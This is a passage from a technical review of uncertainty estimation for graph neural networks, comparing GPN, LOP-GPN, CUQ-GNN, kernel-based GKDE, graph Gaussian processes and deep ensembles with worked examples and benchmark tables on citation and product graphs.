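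However, neither pool reproduces this inference. Assume for simplicity that the paper's own features carry no weight and that every neighbour has 40 counts for its own class. As the neighbourhood grows, the shares of the two classes approach 80% and 20%. GPN's prediction stays near 80% however many neighbours there are. The linear pool keeps a fifth of its weight on the wrong peak, and its mutual information falls from 0.591 at an even split to 0.417 and no further. The argument supports calling the initial conflict epistemic, but linear pooling does not remove the conflict as data arrive. Meneghini and colleagues conclude more generally that LOP-GPN keeps some epistemic uncertainty even with unlimited data.

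The growth argument also concerns a fixed node in a growing graph, whereas a test set contains nodes of all ages. In the Barabási–Albert model, half of the nodes arrived after the graph had reached half its present size, so their expected number of links is at most 1.41 times what they started with. The benchmark citation graphs are also sparse, so most of their papers are far from the limit. Meneghini and colleagues report an average of 2.7 links per paper for CiteSeer and 5.5 for CoraML.

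The argument also depends heavily on homophily. The Barabási–Albert model has no classes, so a growing neighbourhood does not by itself imply that new neighbours agree. A paper that combines two fields may keep attracting citations from both, and the conflict among its neighbours would then persist even in an infinite graph. Damke and Hüllermeier concede in the CUQ-GNN paper that one can rarely know in advance which situation applies, and that it may vary across regions of the same graph.

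### LOP-GPN: mixing the distributions

LOP-GPN, short for linear opinion pooled Graph Posterior Network, keeps GPN's encoder, class densities and PageRank weights. It changes only the pooling:

$$Q_v^{\text{agg}}=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,Q_u .$$

The weights must sum to one here, since otherwise the result is not a probability density. LOP-GPN therefore uses the random-walk matrix. Aleatoric uncertainty becomes the weighted average of the nodes' own aleatoric uncertainties, so a conflict between clear neighbours no longer raises it. Meneghini and colleagues split the mutual information of the mixture into two parts:

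$$\mathrm{EU}(Q_v^{\text{agg}})=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,\mathrm{EU}(Q_u)+\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\theta_u\,\Vert\,\bar\theta_v\big).$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty of the individual nodes, and the second measures how far their predictions lie from the pooled prediction. In the example these are 0.010 and 0.575, so nearly all of the total comes from disagreement between the nodes.

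Linear pooling also gives each node its full PageRank weight regardless of its evidence, whereas in GPN a node with few counts has little influence on the class proportions. If B's features are corrupted and its counts are zero, GPN still gives B a 94.9% probability of the first class, with a total uncertainty of 0.200. LOP-GPN mixes A's confident distribution with B's flat one, which gives 71.2% and 0.601. The corrupted node stands out much more clearly, but the clean node A's probability of the first class also falls, from 95.9% to 76.5%. Linear pooling thus violates the principle of Eswaran and colleagues that more certain neighbours should have more influence.

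#### Training

GPN's loss includes the differential entropy of the pooled distribution, which has no closed form for a mixture of Dirichlet distributions. LOP-GPN uses bounds instead:

$$\sum_u\Pi_{vu}H(Q_u)\;\le\;H(Q_v^{\text{agg}})\;\le\;\sum_u\Pi_{vu}H(Q_u)+H(\Pi_v),$$

where $H(\Pi_v)$ is the entropy of the weights themselves. *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for any mixture by writing the joint entropy of a draw and its component in two ways. The lower bound is exact when all components are identical. The upper bound is exact when each draw reveals which component it came from. In the example the bounds are −2.74 and −2.05, and the mixture practically attains the upper one because its peaks barely overlap.

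Putting the lower bound on entropy into the loss gives an upper bound on the loss, which LOP-GPN minimises. In the form that Meneghini and colleagues give, the loss for a labelled node $v$ with class $y$ is

$$\mathcal L_v=\sum_u\Pi_{vu}\Big(\psi(\alpha_{u,0})-\psi(\alpha_{u,y})-\lambda H(Q_u)\Big).$$

This is GPN's single-node loss, applied to every node near $v$ with $v$'s label as the target. Meneghini and colleagues regroup the sum by $u$ and find that each node's training target is a soft label, a PageRank-weighted combination of the known labels around it.

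Soft labels partly undo the purpose of the method. Suppose A and B are both labelled, with different classes. A's soft label is then 0.556 for the first class and 0.444 for the second. If the encoder could set A's counts freely, with $\lambda=10^{-3}$ the loss would be lowest at 556 and 444 counts, and at the reverse for B. The pooled distribution at A would then have about 0.69 of aleatoric uncertainty and less than 0.01 of epistemic uncertainty, much as in GPN. The cause is the cross-entropy term, which is linear in the mixture, so using an exact entropy would not remove this pull towards split counts. LOP-GPN therefore represents a conflict as epistemic mainly where the training labels did not already include both sides of it. The effect of soft labels is probably modest on five of the six benchmark graphs, where only 5% of nodes have training labels and two labelled nodes in conflict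 are seldom neighbours. It may be larger on OGBN Arxiv, which comes with its own split and has training labels for more than half of its nodes.

LOP-GPN uses the upper bound for its differential-entropy score, which adds the entropy of the weights even when all neighbours agree. A node whose weight is spread evenly over 100 nodes gets an extra 4.6, compared with 0.7 for two nodes, so the score partly measures neighbourhood size.

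#### Cost

GPN doesn't need the PageRank matrix, because it can spread a table of counts in ten steps that each take little compute. LOP-GPN uses the matrix entries as mixture weights, so Damke and Hüllermeier compute the matrix explicitly. To keep it sparse, they move every weight below a threshold $\delta$ back to the diagonal after each multiplication. A row that sums to one has at most $1/\delta$ entries of size $\delta$ or more. With $\delta=0.001$, a row for OGBN Arxiv would have at most 1,000 non-zero entries out of 169,343. They applied the approximation on all datasets except CoraML and CiteSeer.

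The threshold affects hubs most. With $\delta=0.001$ and a weight of 0.1 on the node itself, each neighbour of a node with 1,000 links would start with a weight of 0.0009. These weights are below the threshold, so they would all return to the diagonal, and the hub would be classified from its own features alone. Without the approximation, memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Meneghini and colleagues could not run LOP-GPN on OGBN Arxiv with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory.

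Most of this overhead looks avoidable. The mean prediction, the aleatoric uncertainty and every term in the training loss are weighted averages over nodes, so GPN's iteration could compute them directly. Subtracting the aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the mean prediction then gives the mutual information. Only the entropy of the weights requires the weights themselves.

### Where mixing helps and where it fails

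Damke and Hüllermeier compared LOP-GPN with GPN on six graphs: three citation graphs (CoraML, CiteSeer and PubMed), two graphs of products bought together (Amazon Photos and Amazon Computers), and OGBN Arxiv. On accuracy-rejection curves, LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN at almost all rejection rates. Part of this advantage comes from better classification rather than better uncertainty estimates. For instance, with some classes withheld on Amazon Computers, LOP-GPN classified 90.3% of the remaining nodes correctly, compared with 82.2% for GPN, so its curve is likely to start higher there.

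Mutual information was the exception. When it was used to decide which nodes to reject, LOP-GPN's accuracy on CiteSeer and the two Amazon graphs dropped at high rejection rates, where only the nodes rated most certain remained. Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that some of those nodes had flat, uninformed distributions, for which mutual information can be lower than for a mixture of two confident ones.

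Detection of withheld classes exposes the same weakness. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with GPN in its symmetric version.

| Dataset | GPN: total | GPN: mutual information | LOP-GPN: total | LOP-GPN: aleatoric | LOP-GPN: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 85.51 | 86.23 | 85.67 | 88.51 | 45.18 |
| CiteSeer | 81.53 | 76.78 | 82.19 | 80.57 | 73.09 |
| Amazon Photos | 76.29 | 86.54 | 86.50 | 83.88 | 80.02 |
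| Amazon Computers | 79.17 | 76.65 | 85.00 | 88.08 | 68.40 |
| PubMed | 69.87 | 72.95 | 68.96 | 69.10 | 66.28 |
| OGBN Arxiv | 67.08 | 66.92 | 66.77 | 68.12 | 54.58 |

LOP-GPN's mutual information does worse than its aleatoric uncertainty on every dataset. On CoraML, its AUROC is 45.18%, so papers from unknown fields tend to look slightly less uncertain than ordinary ones. Meneghini and colleagues reran the CoraML test and also found a lower AUROC for mutual information (50.7%) than for aleatoric uncertainty (86.5%).

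The two-part formula suggests why. Papers from an unknown field cite one another, and if their features all yield flat distributions, their predictions agree. With two classes, the mutual information of such a paper is 0.193. An ordinary paper with 90% of its weight on Dir(41, 1) and 10% on Dir(1, 41) has a higher mutual information, 0.263. A single neighbour with a confident prediction for a different class can thus make a familiar paper look more uncertain than one about which the model has no evidence. Such neighbours are common on CoraML, where about a fifth of links join different classes.

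Disagreement may be a better guide to likely errors. *probly*, co-written by Damke and Hüllermeier, illustrates this with a small synthetic graph. LOP-GPN's epistemic uncertainty was high near the boundaries between clusters, where all its misclassified nodes lay. GPN's uncertainty was spread more evenly, with high values across most of one cluster. One synthetic graph is weak evidence, but this result fits the accuracy-rejection curves better than the CoraML result does.

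For nodes with coin-flip features, the comparison depends heavily on the measure. LOP-GPN had the highest AUROC for total uncertainty on five of the six graphs, for example 79.2% on Amazon Photos, compared with 54.6% for GPN. With differential entropy, however, GPN scored between 80.2% and 97.1%, and on every graph it beat LOP-GPN's best score by any measure. This is puzzling because on CoraML neither GPN's evidence nor the entropy of its mean separated the corrupted papers much better than guessing. Differential entropy depends on the same Dirichlet parameters, so some finer pattern in them, or a numerical artefact, must account for the gap.

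### CUQ-GNN: learning how to pool

LOP-GPN replaces one fixed rule with another. If nobody knows in advance whether a conflict is reducible, the rule could instead come from the data. Decision analysts distinguish axiomatic pooling, which applies a fixed formula to independent opinions, from behavioural pooling, in which the experts talk to each other and produce a joint opinion. Damke and Hüllermeier liken a graph convolution to the second kind, with a node's neighbourhood as the committee. CUQ-GNN, for committee-based uncertainty quantification, computes

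$$\text{CUQ-GNN}(X,A)=\mathrm{PostNet}\big(\mathrm{GNN}(h(X),A)\,W\big).$$

An ordinary network $h$ first encodes each node's features. A graph network then mixes the encodings along the edges, and the matrix $W$ compresses the result to a latent position. The class densities then convert these positions into counts. GPN instead applies the densities before mixing.

Mixing the nodes' latent positions before computing their counts makes a conflict between them appear as missing evidence. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, the two class densities are normal with standard deviation 1 and centres at −3 and 3, and the maximum count is 40. Node A starts at −3 and node B at 3. If the graph network mixes their positions with the PageRank weights, A moves to −0.33, in the gap between the classes, where its counts are only 1.1 and 0.15. The mutual information is 0.127, between GPN's 0.012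 and the mixture's 0.585.

This outcome depends on which training nodes lie in the gap. If many labelled nodes had mixed neighbourhoods, they would lie in the gap and make the density there high. A new node with a similar conflict among its neighbours would then receive high pseudo-counts split between the classes, as in GPN. The graph network can also learn to distinguish kinds of conflict that a fixed average would merge.

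However, the theorems about GPN's pooling no longer apply. A neighbour with more evidence need not lower a node's epistemic uncertainty, and there is no separate feature evidence to show which node was unusual. Mixing early also exposes clean nodes to their neighbours' corrupted features. Damke and Hüllermeier think the trade-off is justified because they doubt that the axioms hold on real graphs. They add that CUQ-GNN assumes neither homophily nor irreducible conflict. Their experiments do not test the claim about homophily, since all six graphs are homophilic and so are the three graph networks they tried: APPNP, the GCN, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns a weight for each neighbour.

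On clean data, all three versions of CUQ-GNN came close to 100% accuracy at high rejection rates, while GPN stayed further below. No version was best on every graph. On the Amazon graphs, the accuracy curves of GPN and LOP-GPN fell at high rejection rates under the entropy-based measures. The APPNP version of CUQ-GNN also failed there under mutual information, where its curve was nearly flat, although its curve for total evidence rose.

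Results for unfamiliar nodes were mixed. The next table shows each method's highest AUROC, in percent, across five uncertainty measures. For CUQ-GNN, it shows the highest across all three versions as well, which favours that method.

| Dataset | Withheld classes: GPN | LOP-GPN | CUQ-GNN | Normal noise: GPN | LOP-GPN | CUQ-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 89.15 | 88.51 | 81.20 | 96.80 | 83.69 | 91.24 |
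| CiteSeer | 81.53 | 82.19 | 80.11 | 93.22 | 86.81 | 94.84 |
| Amazon Photos | 87.50 | 86.50 | 78.82 | 91.07 | 95.74 | 93.41 |
| Amazon Computers | 83.77 | 88.08 | 79.78 | 89.62 | 98.15 | 90.44 |
| PubMed | 73.62 | 69.10 | 65.22 | 96.41 | 91.84 | 93.45 |
| OGBN Arxiv | 68.79 | 68.12 | 69.65 | 77.45 | 92.39 | 93.59 |

Even with that advantage, CUQ-GNN had the lowest score for withheld classes on five of the six graphs. Its APPNP version scored 50.65% with mutual information on Amazon Computers, no better than guessing. Plain APPNP, which uses no densities, reached 85.80% on CiteSeer, above all three evidential methods. CUQ-GNN probably does poorly because its graph network learns only to separate the known classes, so it can map an unknown class onto one of them before any density is computed. GPN's encoder can do the same, but GPN then averages evidence over the neighbourhood, which helps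 when the neighbours are also unfamiliar.

Under normally distributed noise, each method led on two graphs, although other runs of GPN contradict its results in this test. The methods differed more in how well they could still classify the nodes. On CoraML, the three versions of CUQ-GNN reached accuracies between 26.9% and 30.6%, compared with 82% for LOP-GPN. In LOP-GPN's linear pool, a flat Dirichlet distribution favours no class, so the clean neighbours determine the prediction. In CUQ-GNN, the noise enters the graph network as large, arbitrary numbers and can swamp the neighbours' signal before the model uses the densities.

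Some of these results have proved hard to reproduce. With the recommended settings, Meneghini and colleagues obtained an accuracy of only 5% to 7% on OGBN Arxiv for the GCN and GAT versions of CUQ-GNN, where Damke and Hüllermeier had reported about 73% with some classes withheld. The difference in the number of classes cannot explain so large a gap. On CoraML, the rerun agreed with the original on the main point, that GPN detects withheld classes better than CUQ-GNN. GPN had an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 76.1% for the best CUQ-GNN version.

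## Evidence from distance to labelled nodes: graph kernels and Gaussian processes

GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN all derive their counts from a density over features. Known labels are another source of evidence. A paper one citation away from several labelled neural-network papers is probably about neural networks, whatever words its abstract contains. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, based an evidential method on this idea a year before GPN. Gaussian processes on graphs use the same kind of information.

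### A kernel on path length

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate Graph-based Kernel Dirichlet distribution Estimation (GKDE). Each labelled node adds evidence for its own class at every other node. The amount depends on $d$, the number of links on the shortest path between the two nodes:

$$g(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The GKDE experiments used a bandwidth of $\sigma=1$ on every dataset. At this bandwidth, a label contributes 0.399 at distance 0, 0.242 at distance 1, 0.054 at distance 2 and 0.0044 at distance 3. GKDE sums these contributions for each class and adds a prior count of 1 to each sum.

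Suppose there are two classes, and a paper is one link from a labelled paper of the first class and three links from a labelled paper of the second. Its evidence is 0.242 for the first class and 0.0044 for the second, so the nearer label counts 55 times as much. The resulting distribution, Dir(1.242, 1.004), gives the first class a probability of 55.3%. With twenty labelled papers of the first class at distance 1 and none of the second nearby, this would rise to 85%.

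How much evidence one label adds is again a design choice. A label on the paper itself adds only 0.4 counts, whereas the ordinary Bayesian update would add 1. Doubling the bandwidth $\sigma$ halves the contribution at distance 0 and multiplies the contribution at distance 3 by about 15, so $\sigma$ determines how much a label counts as well as how far its influence extends.

GKDE gives a node no more evidence than any other node that is at least as close to every labelled node. Zhao and colleagues prove this and infer that OOD nodes should have little evidence. The inference holds only if OOD nodes are far from the labelled nodes.

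### Vacuity and dissonance

Vacuity (too little evidence) and dissonance (conflicting evidence) come from subjective logic, a formalism for opinions based on incomplete evidence. Dividing each class's count $\beta_c$ by the Dirichlet total $\alpha_0$ gives the belief $b_c$ in that class. The remainder, $C/\alpha_0$, is the vacuity, so the beliefs and the vacuity sum to one. Dissonance is

$$\sum_c b_c\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne c}b_j\,\mathrm{Bal}(b_j,b_c)}{\sum_{j\ne c}b_j},\qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_j,b_c)=1-\frac{|b_j-b_c|}{b_j+b_c}.$$

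The balance is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With two classes, dissonance is twice the smaller belief.

| Situation | Counts | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to any labelled node | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Labels of different classes at distances 1 and 3 | (0.242, 0.004) | 0.890 | 0.004 |
| Labels of different classes, both at distance 1 | (0.242, 0.242) | 0.805 | 0.195 |
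| GPN's average of two confident, conflicting nodes | (22.2, 17.8) | 0.048 | 0.848 |

Dissonance cannot exceed the sum of the beliefs, so a node cannot score high on both measures. The entropy of the mean is at or near its maximum in all four rows, so it cannot separate them. Mutual information is far higher for Dir(1,1) than for Dir(100,100), so Zhao and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that it cannot separate missing from conflicting evidence either.

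### Training a network towards the kernel's counts

GKDE ignores features, so Zhao and colleagues use it only to guide a graph network. Their full model, S-BGCN-T-K, is a subjective Bayesian GCN with a teacher (T) and the kernel (K). It replaces the final softmax of a GCN with a ReLU, whose outputs become Dirichlet parameters. The training loss has three parts.

The first is the expected squared error at each labelled node,

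$$\sum_c\left[(y_c-\bar\theta_c)^2+\frac{\bar\theta_c(1-\bar\theta_c)}{\alpha_0+1}\right],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The second term in the brackets is the variance of the class probability. It shrinks as evidence grows, so this loss, like GPN's, rewards evidence at labelled nodes. The second part penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and GKDE's. The third does the same for the network's class probabilities and those of an ordinary GCN, the teacher. Zhao and colleagues call the GKDE distribution a prior, but it already contains the training labels, which the squared error then uses again.

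The Bayesian part is dropout, which switches off random hidden units. The model keeps dropout on at prediction time and averages the outputs of 100 passes. A separate epistemic score measures how much the passes disagree, using the mutual information between the label and the network's weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained with 20 labelled nodes per class. For OOD detection they withheld one to five classes, depending on the dataset. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the full model.

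| Dataset | Misclassified: vacuity | Misclassified: dissonance | Misclassified: entropy | OOD: vacuity | OOD: dissonance | OOD: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.6 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 87.6 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| CiteSeer | 65.4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 84.8 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| PubMed | 64.1 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 72.2 |
| Amazon Photos | 66.0 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 93.4 | 76.4 | 91.4 |
| Amazon Computers | 65.0 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 80.9 |
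| Coauthor Physics | 80.2 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

Dissonance was best at detecting misclassified nodes on all six graphs, beating the entropy of a plain GCN by 2.5 to 6.1 points, and vacuity was best at detecting OOD nodes. However, the two sets of results come from networks trained with different weights on the GKDE term, 0.001 for misclassification and 0.1 for OOD detection, so a single network may not reproduce both.

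Much of vacuity's success at detecting OOD nodes comes from the kernel. Without the GKDE term, its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 64.0% on Amazon Photos and from 82.3% to 53.7% on Amazon Computers, and it performed worse than dissonance and entropy on both graphs. On the other four graphs, its AUROC fell by 2.6 to 6.2 points. Vacuity from a Dirichlet output alone is therefore not a reliable sign of unfamiliar nodes.

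The dropout score did worse than vacuity on every graph in the OOD test, with an AUROC of 32.2% on Amazon Photos. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is semi-supervised training, in which the network processes the features of unlabelled OOD nodes while it is being trained. They tested this on images, with 50 labelled digits and an unlabelled set of half digits and half clothing. After ordinary supervised training, average epistemic uncertainty was higher for clothing (0.249) than for digits (0.140). After virtual adversarial training, which also uses the unlabelled images, it was lower for clothing (0.049) than for digits (0.116).

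When Meneghini and colleagues reran S-BGCN-T-K on PubMed, its mutual information detected nodes from withheld classes with an AUROC of 50.7%, no better than guessing. It perfectly detected nodes corrupted with normally distributed features, while the aleatoric score had an AUROC of only 0.6% on the same task. Most likely each dropout pass made confident predictions for the corrupted nodes, but different passes favoured different classes.

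### Gaussian processes on a graph

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values at all nodes as one draw from a joint normal distribution. Its covariance matrix $K$, also called the kernel, specifies how strongly the values at each pair of nodes vary together. If we observe the values at a set of nodes $L$, with noise variance $s^2$, the variance that remains at node $v$ is

$$K_{vv}-K_{vL}\,(K_{LL}+s^2I)^{-1}K_{Lv}.$$

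GKDE's function of path length cannot always serve as $K$. For example, if four papers form a ring and the function is scaled so that every paper has variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.607 and opposite papers have covariance 0.135. The variance of $f_1-f_2+f_3-f_4$ would then be $4-8\times0.607+4\times0.135=-0.31$, but a variance cannot be negative. GKDE avoids this problem because it only adds up weights.

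Borovitskiy, Mostowsky and colleagues (2020), in *Matérn Gaussian Processes on Graphs*, build a valid covariance from the graph Laplacian $\Delta=D-A$, where $D$ holds each node's number of links:

$$K=\left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}I+\Delta\right)^{-\nu}.$$

This is the graph version of the Matérn kernel, a standard choice for data in Euclidean space. The length scale $\kappa$ controls how far correlations extend, and $\nu$ controls smoothness. The matrix is a valid covariance matrix because the Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues.

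Take four papers in a chain, with $\nu=1$ and $\kappa^2=2$, and observe the value at the first paper without noise.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before the observation | 0.619 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.619 |
| Variance after the observation | 0 | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.615 |

The remaining variance grows with distance from the label. Observing the label removes 19% of the variance at paper 2 but less than 1% at paper 4. Part of the difference between papers 3 and 4 existed before the observation, because paper 4 has fewer links. Borovitskiy and colleagues show that prior variance depends on the graph in complicated ways. For example, the centre of a star graph has much lower prior variance than its outer nodes. A ranking of nodes by variance therefore reflects both their distance from labels and their position in the graph.

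The observed values do not appear in the variance formula. Two neighbours with opposite values reduce the variance exactly as much as two that agree, so the variance resembles vacuity and does not measure dissonance. This holds for regression with Gaussian noise. For classification, Borovitskiy and colleagues use one function per class and an approximate posterior, whose variance can depend on the labels.

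They first applied the model to traffic speeds on San Jose's highways, a graph of 1,016 nodes, training on 250 measured speeds. The standard deviation of its predictions increased with distance from the sensors. They then classified the papers in Cora using only citations and 140 labels, and reached 79% accuracy. Kipf and Welling's GCN, which also used the papers' words, reached 81.5% on a different split.

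However, because the model does not use the words in a paper, garbling the abstract changes neither the prediction nor the variance as long as the paper's citations stay the same. Some other graph Gaussian processes do include node features.

### Cost on large graphs

Exact computation with a graph Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Going from the 2,485 papers in Cora's largest connected component to the 169,343 in OGBN Arxiv multiplies the work by about 316,000. On OGBN Arxiv, the Matérn model did not finish within Stadler and colleagues' limits of 12 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory per training run.

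Borovitskiy and colleagues offer several ways to reduce the computation. One keeps only the 500 smoothest patterns of variation on the graph, which loses fine detail. Another restricts $\nu$ to small whole numbers, for which the inverse of $K$ has few non-zero entries on a sparse graph. *Graph Random Features for Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the kernel from random walks. Several walks from each node produce a short list of visited nodes with weights, and the overlap between two nodes' lists estimates their covariance. Under mild assumptions, inference then takes time proportional to $N^{3/2}$. Zhang and colleagues used this method to search for the highest value on graphs of more than a million nodes, using one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The method removes much of the computational objection, but they did not test whether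 its variances detect shifted nodes in classification.

GKDE requires less computation than an exact Gaussian process. Stadler and colleagues give its complexity as on the order of $N^2$. A label four links away contributes only 0.00013 counts, so stopping the search at that distance would leave out little evidence.

### Nearby labels or typical features

GKDE and GPN can disagree about the same paper. GKDE gives a garbled paper beside three labelled ones 0.73 counts, the same as it would give a clean paper in that position, while the garbled paper's feature evidence in GPN is close to zero. Conversely, a paper with ordinary words in a part of the graph with no labelled papers gets ample evidence from GPN and almost none from GKDE.

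The test with withheld classes suits GKDE because nodes of those classes tend to lie far from every label. None of them has a training label, and under homophily they mostly link to one another. But GKDE gives equally little evidence to a paper from a known class that is just as far from the labels. It measures how well the labels cover the graph, which helps in deciding what to label next but does not establish that a node is unfamiliar.

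Shortest-path distances are also sensitive to single links. If a paper from an unknown field is four links from the nearest labelled paper, one stray citation to that paper raises its label's contribution about 1,800-fold, from 0.00013 to 0.242, and puts the citing paper's neighbours within two links of the label. Personalised PageRank weighs all paths, so one extra link among many changes GPN's average much less. Hart and colleagues describe label propagation as a variant of the same idea that uses the density of labelled nodes in a neighbourhood instead of distance.

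Unlike GPN, GKDE accumulates evidence. Doubling the number of labels at each distance doubles the counts, and Meneghini and colleagues found that the uncertainty of models trained with GKDE fell as graphs grew. In GPN, extra labels change the counts only through what the encoder and flows learn.

The full S-BGCN-T-K uses both features and distances but mixes them in one network. Stadler and colleagues object that it is hard to tell which part of its uncertainty comes from the node and which from its surroundings.

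### Later revisions

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVINET*, argue that Zhao's model is overconfident, partly because its prior weight always equals the number of classes. Their method learns a prior weight $W$ for each node and defines vacuity as $W$ divided by the sum of $W$ and the evidence. With two classes and ten counts of evidence, the fixed weight gives a vacuity of 0.17, whereas a learned weight of 20 gives 0.67. To represent possible new classes, the method combines the learned regions of all known classes and logically negates the result. A node can then have high vacuity despite having a lot of evidence, so vacuity no longer measures only a shortage of evidence.

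*Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network, the evidential probe, to a trained classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The probe takes the classifier's hidden representation of a node as input and outputs one number, the total evidence $e$. The Dirichlet parameters are $(C+e)\,\tilde p_c$, where $\tilde p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$.

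GPN's main loss, the uncertain cross-entropy, fails to train such a probe. Because the class probabilities are fixed, more evidence lowers the loss even when the classifier is wrong. With two classes and a probability of 0.1 for the true class, the loss falls from 5.71 without evidence to 2.30 with infinite evidence. Yu and colleagues prove that a probe can approach the minimum by increasing the evidence equally for every node, which does not rank the nodes.

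They add two penalties, one of which ties the evidence to a hidden layer with one number per class. Their proof that this works assumes that unknown nodes lie midway between two known classes, where the probe's evidence is lowest. In the same model, an unknown class beyond a known class would receive more evidence than the known class itself.

The other penalty uses the classifier's largest class probability $r$:

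$$\max(0,100-e)^2+\frac{1-r}{r}\,e^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e=100r$. On its own, this penalty would make the evidence proportional to the classifier's confidence, which is an odd target for a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The probe nevertheless did well when Yu and colleagues ranked 14 methods at detecting withheld classes on eight graphs, with five choices of withheld classes per graph. With both penalties, it had the best average rank, 3.8, compared with 5.8 for Zhao's model, 6.0 for GPN and 9.7 for the plain classifier's confidence. Without the penalties, its average rank was 9.2. Zhao's model ranked 1.4 on CiteSeer but last on Coauthor CS, and it has no result on OGBN Arxiv.

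A simpler change, spreading vacuity along the edges, came second. Yu and colleagues applied it to a GCN that outputs Dirichlet parameters directly, without GKDE or a density model. The GCN's average rank improved from 9.5 to 4.9, ahead of both GPN and Zhao's model.

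## Uncertainty from repeated models and random messages

The Bayesian alternative to predicting pseudo-counts is to draw several predictors that all fit the training labels and measure how much they disagree about a node. The training data $\mathcal D$ leave many weight settings $w$ plausible, and the prediction for node $v$ averages over them:

$$p(y_v\mid\mathcal D)=\int p(y_v\mid w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m(y_v).$$

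The uncertainty measures are the same as for a Dirichlet distribution, but they are computed from $M$ probability vectors instead of a density. Suppose one network gives a paper a 90% probability of belonging to the first of two classes, and another gives it 10%. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, 0.693. The average of the two networks' entropies, 0.325, is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both networks give 50%, the total is again 0.693, but the epistemic part is zero.

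This approach needs no density model, but it works only if the predictors disagree where data are missing, and that depends on what makes them differ.

### Where the randomness comes from

| Method | What is random | Networks to train | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Which hidden units are switched on | 1 | $M$ |
| Edge sampling | Which links carry messages | 1 | $M$ |
| Bayesian weights | Every weight, drawn from a learned distribution | 1 | $M$ |
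| Deep ensemble | The starting weights of each network | $M$ | $M$ |

Dropout is the easiest method to add, since most networks already use it in training. But Zhao and colleagues' dropout score did worse than guessing at detecting withheld classes on Amazon Photos.

Edge sampling is specific to graphs. In a simple example, a paper has uninformative words and two neighbours, and each link is dropped with probability one half. If one link remains, the model uses that neighbour's prediction for the paper. If both remain, it averages the two predictions, and if neither remains, it predicts 50%. When the neighbours favour opposite classes at 95%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.247. When both favour the same class at 95%, it is 0.122, and with ten such neighbours it is close to zero. Edge sampling thus treats a conflict between neighbours as epistemic, as LOP-GPN does. But it cannot detect an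 error that all the neighbours share, as when the papers in an unknown field all resemble neural-network papers.

Bayesian weights usually come from variational inference, which replaces each weight with a normal distribution and learns its mean and variance. Some Bayesian graph networks also infer a distribution over the graph's links.

Bayesian methods are not always well calibrated. *Uncertainty Propagation in Node Classification* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) compared several on Cora with 20 labels per class. A plain GCN had an ECE of 20.1%, while two edge-sampling methods had 42.0% and 43.0%. Those two methods were 76% to 77% accurate, so calibration errors this large must be partly due to underconfidence, as with PostNet's counts when spread after training. A variational GCN designed for missing or noisy links had an ECE of 9.6%, but its accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 79.1%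 for the plain GCN.

### Ensembles that barely disagree

Deep ensembles are the usual baseline because they work well on images. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested whether they also work well on graphs. They trained ensembles of five message-passing networks on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. Their main measure was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability, or for regression the probability density, that a model assigns to the correct answer.

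One dataset was the San Jose traffic network on which Borovitskiy and colleagues had tested their Gaussian process. A baseline that predicts the same normal distribution for every road had an NLL of 1.37. A single GCN scored 2.51 and the ensemble 2.39, both worse than the baseline, although their speed estimates were more accurate. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes highest at the sensors, where the speed was known. A GCN with Bayesian weights scored 1.32 and the Gaussian process 0.98.

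The ensembles did slightly better on the other datasets, six of which appear in the table. For regression, the calibration error compares how often prediction intervals contain the true value with how often they should.

| Dataset | Task | NLL: one network | NLL: ensemble | Calibration error: one network | Calibration error: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
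| Tolokers2 | Classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV | Classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews | Regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | Regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9, 5% sample | Regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

A fall of 0.004 in NLL means the ensemble assigns 0.4% more probability to the correct answer. The typical gain on image benchmarks is about 20%. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for the three classification tasks in the table and about 5% for regression. The largest gain on graphs was about 14%, on Chameleon. Ensembles of ten networks gave similar results.

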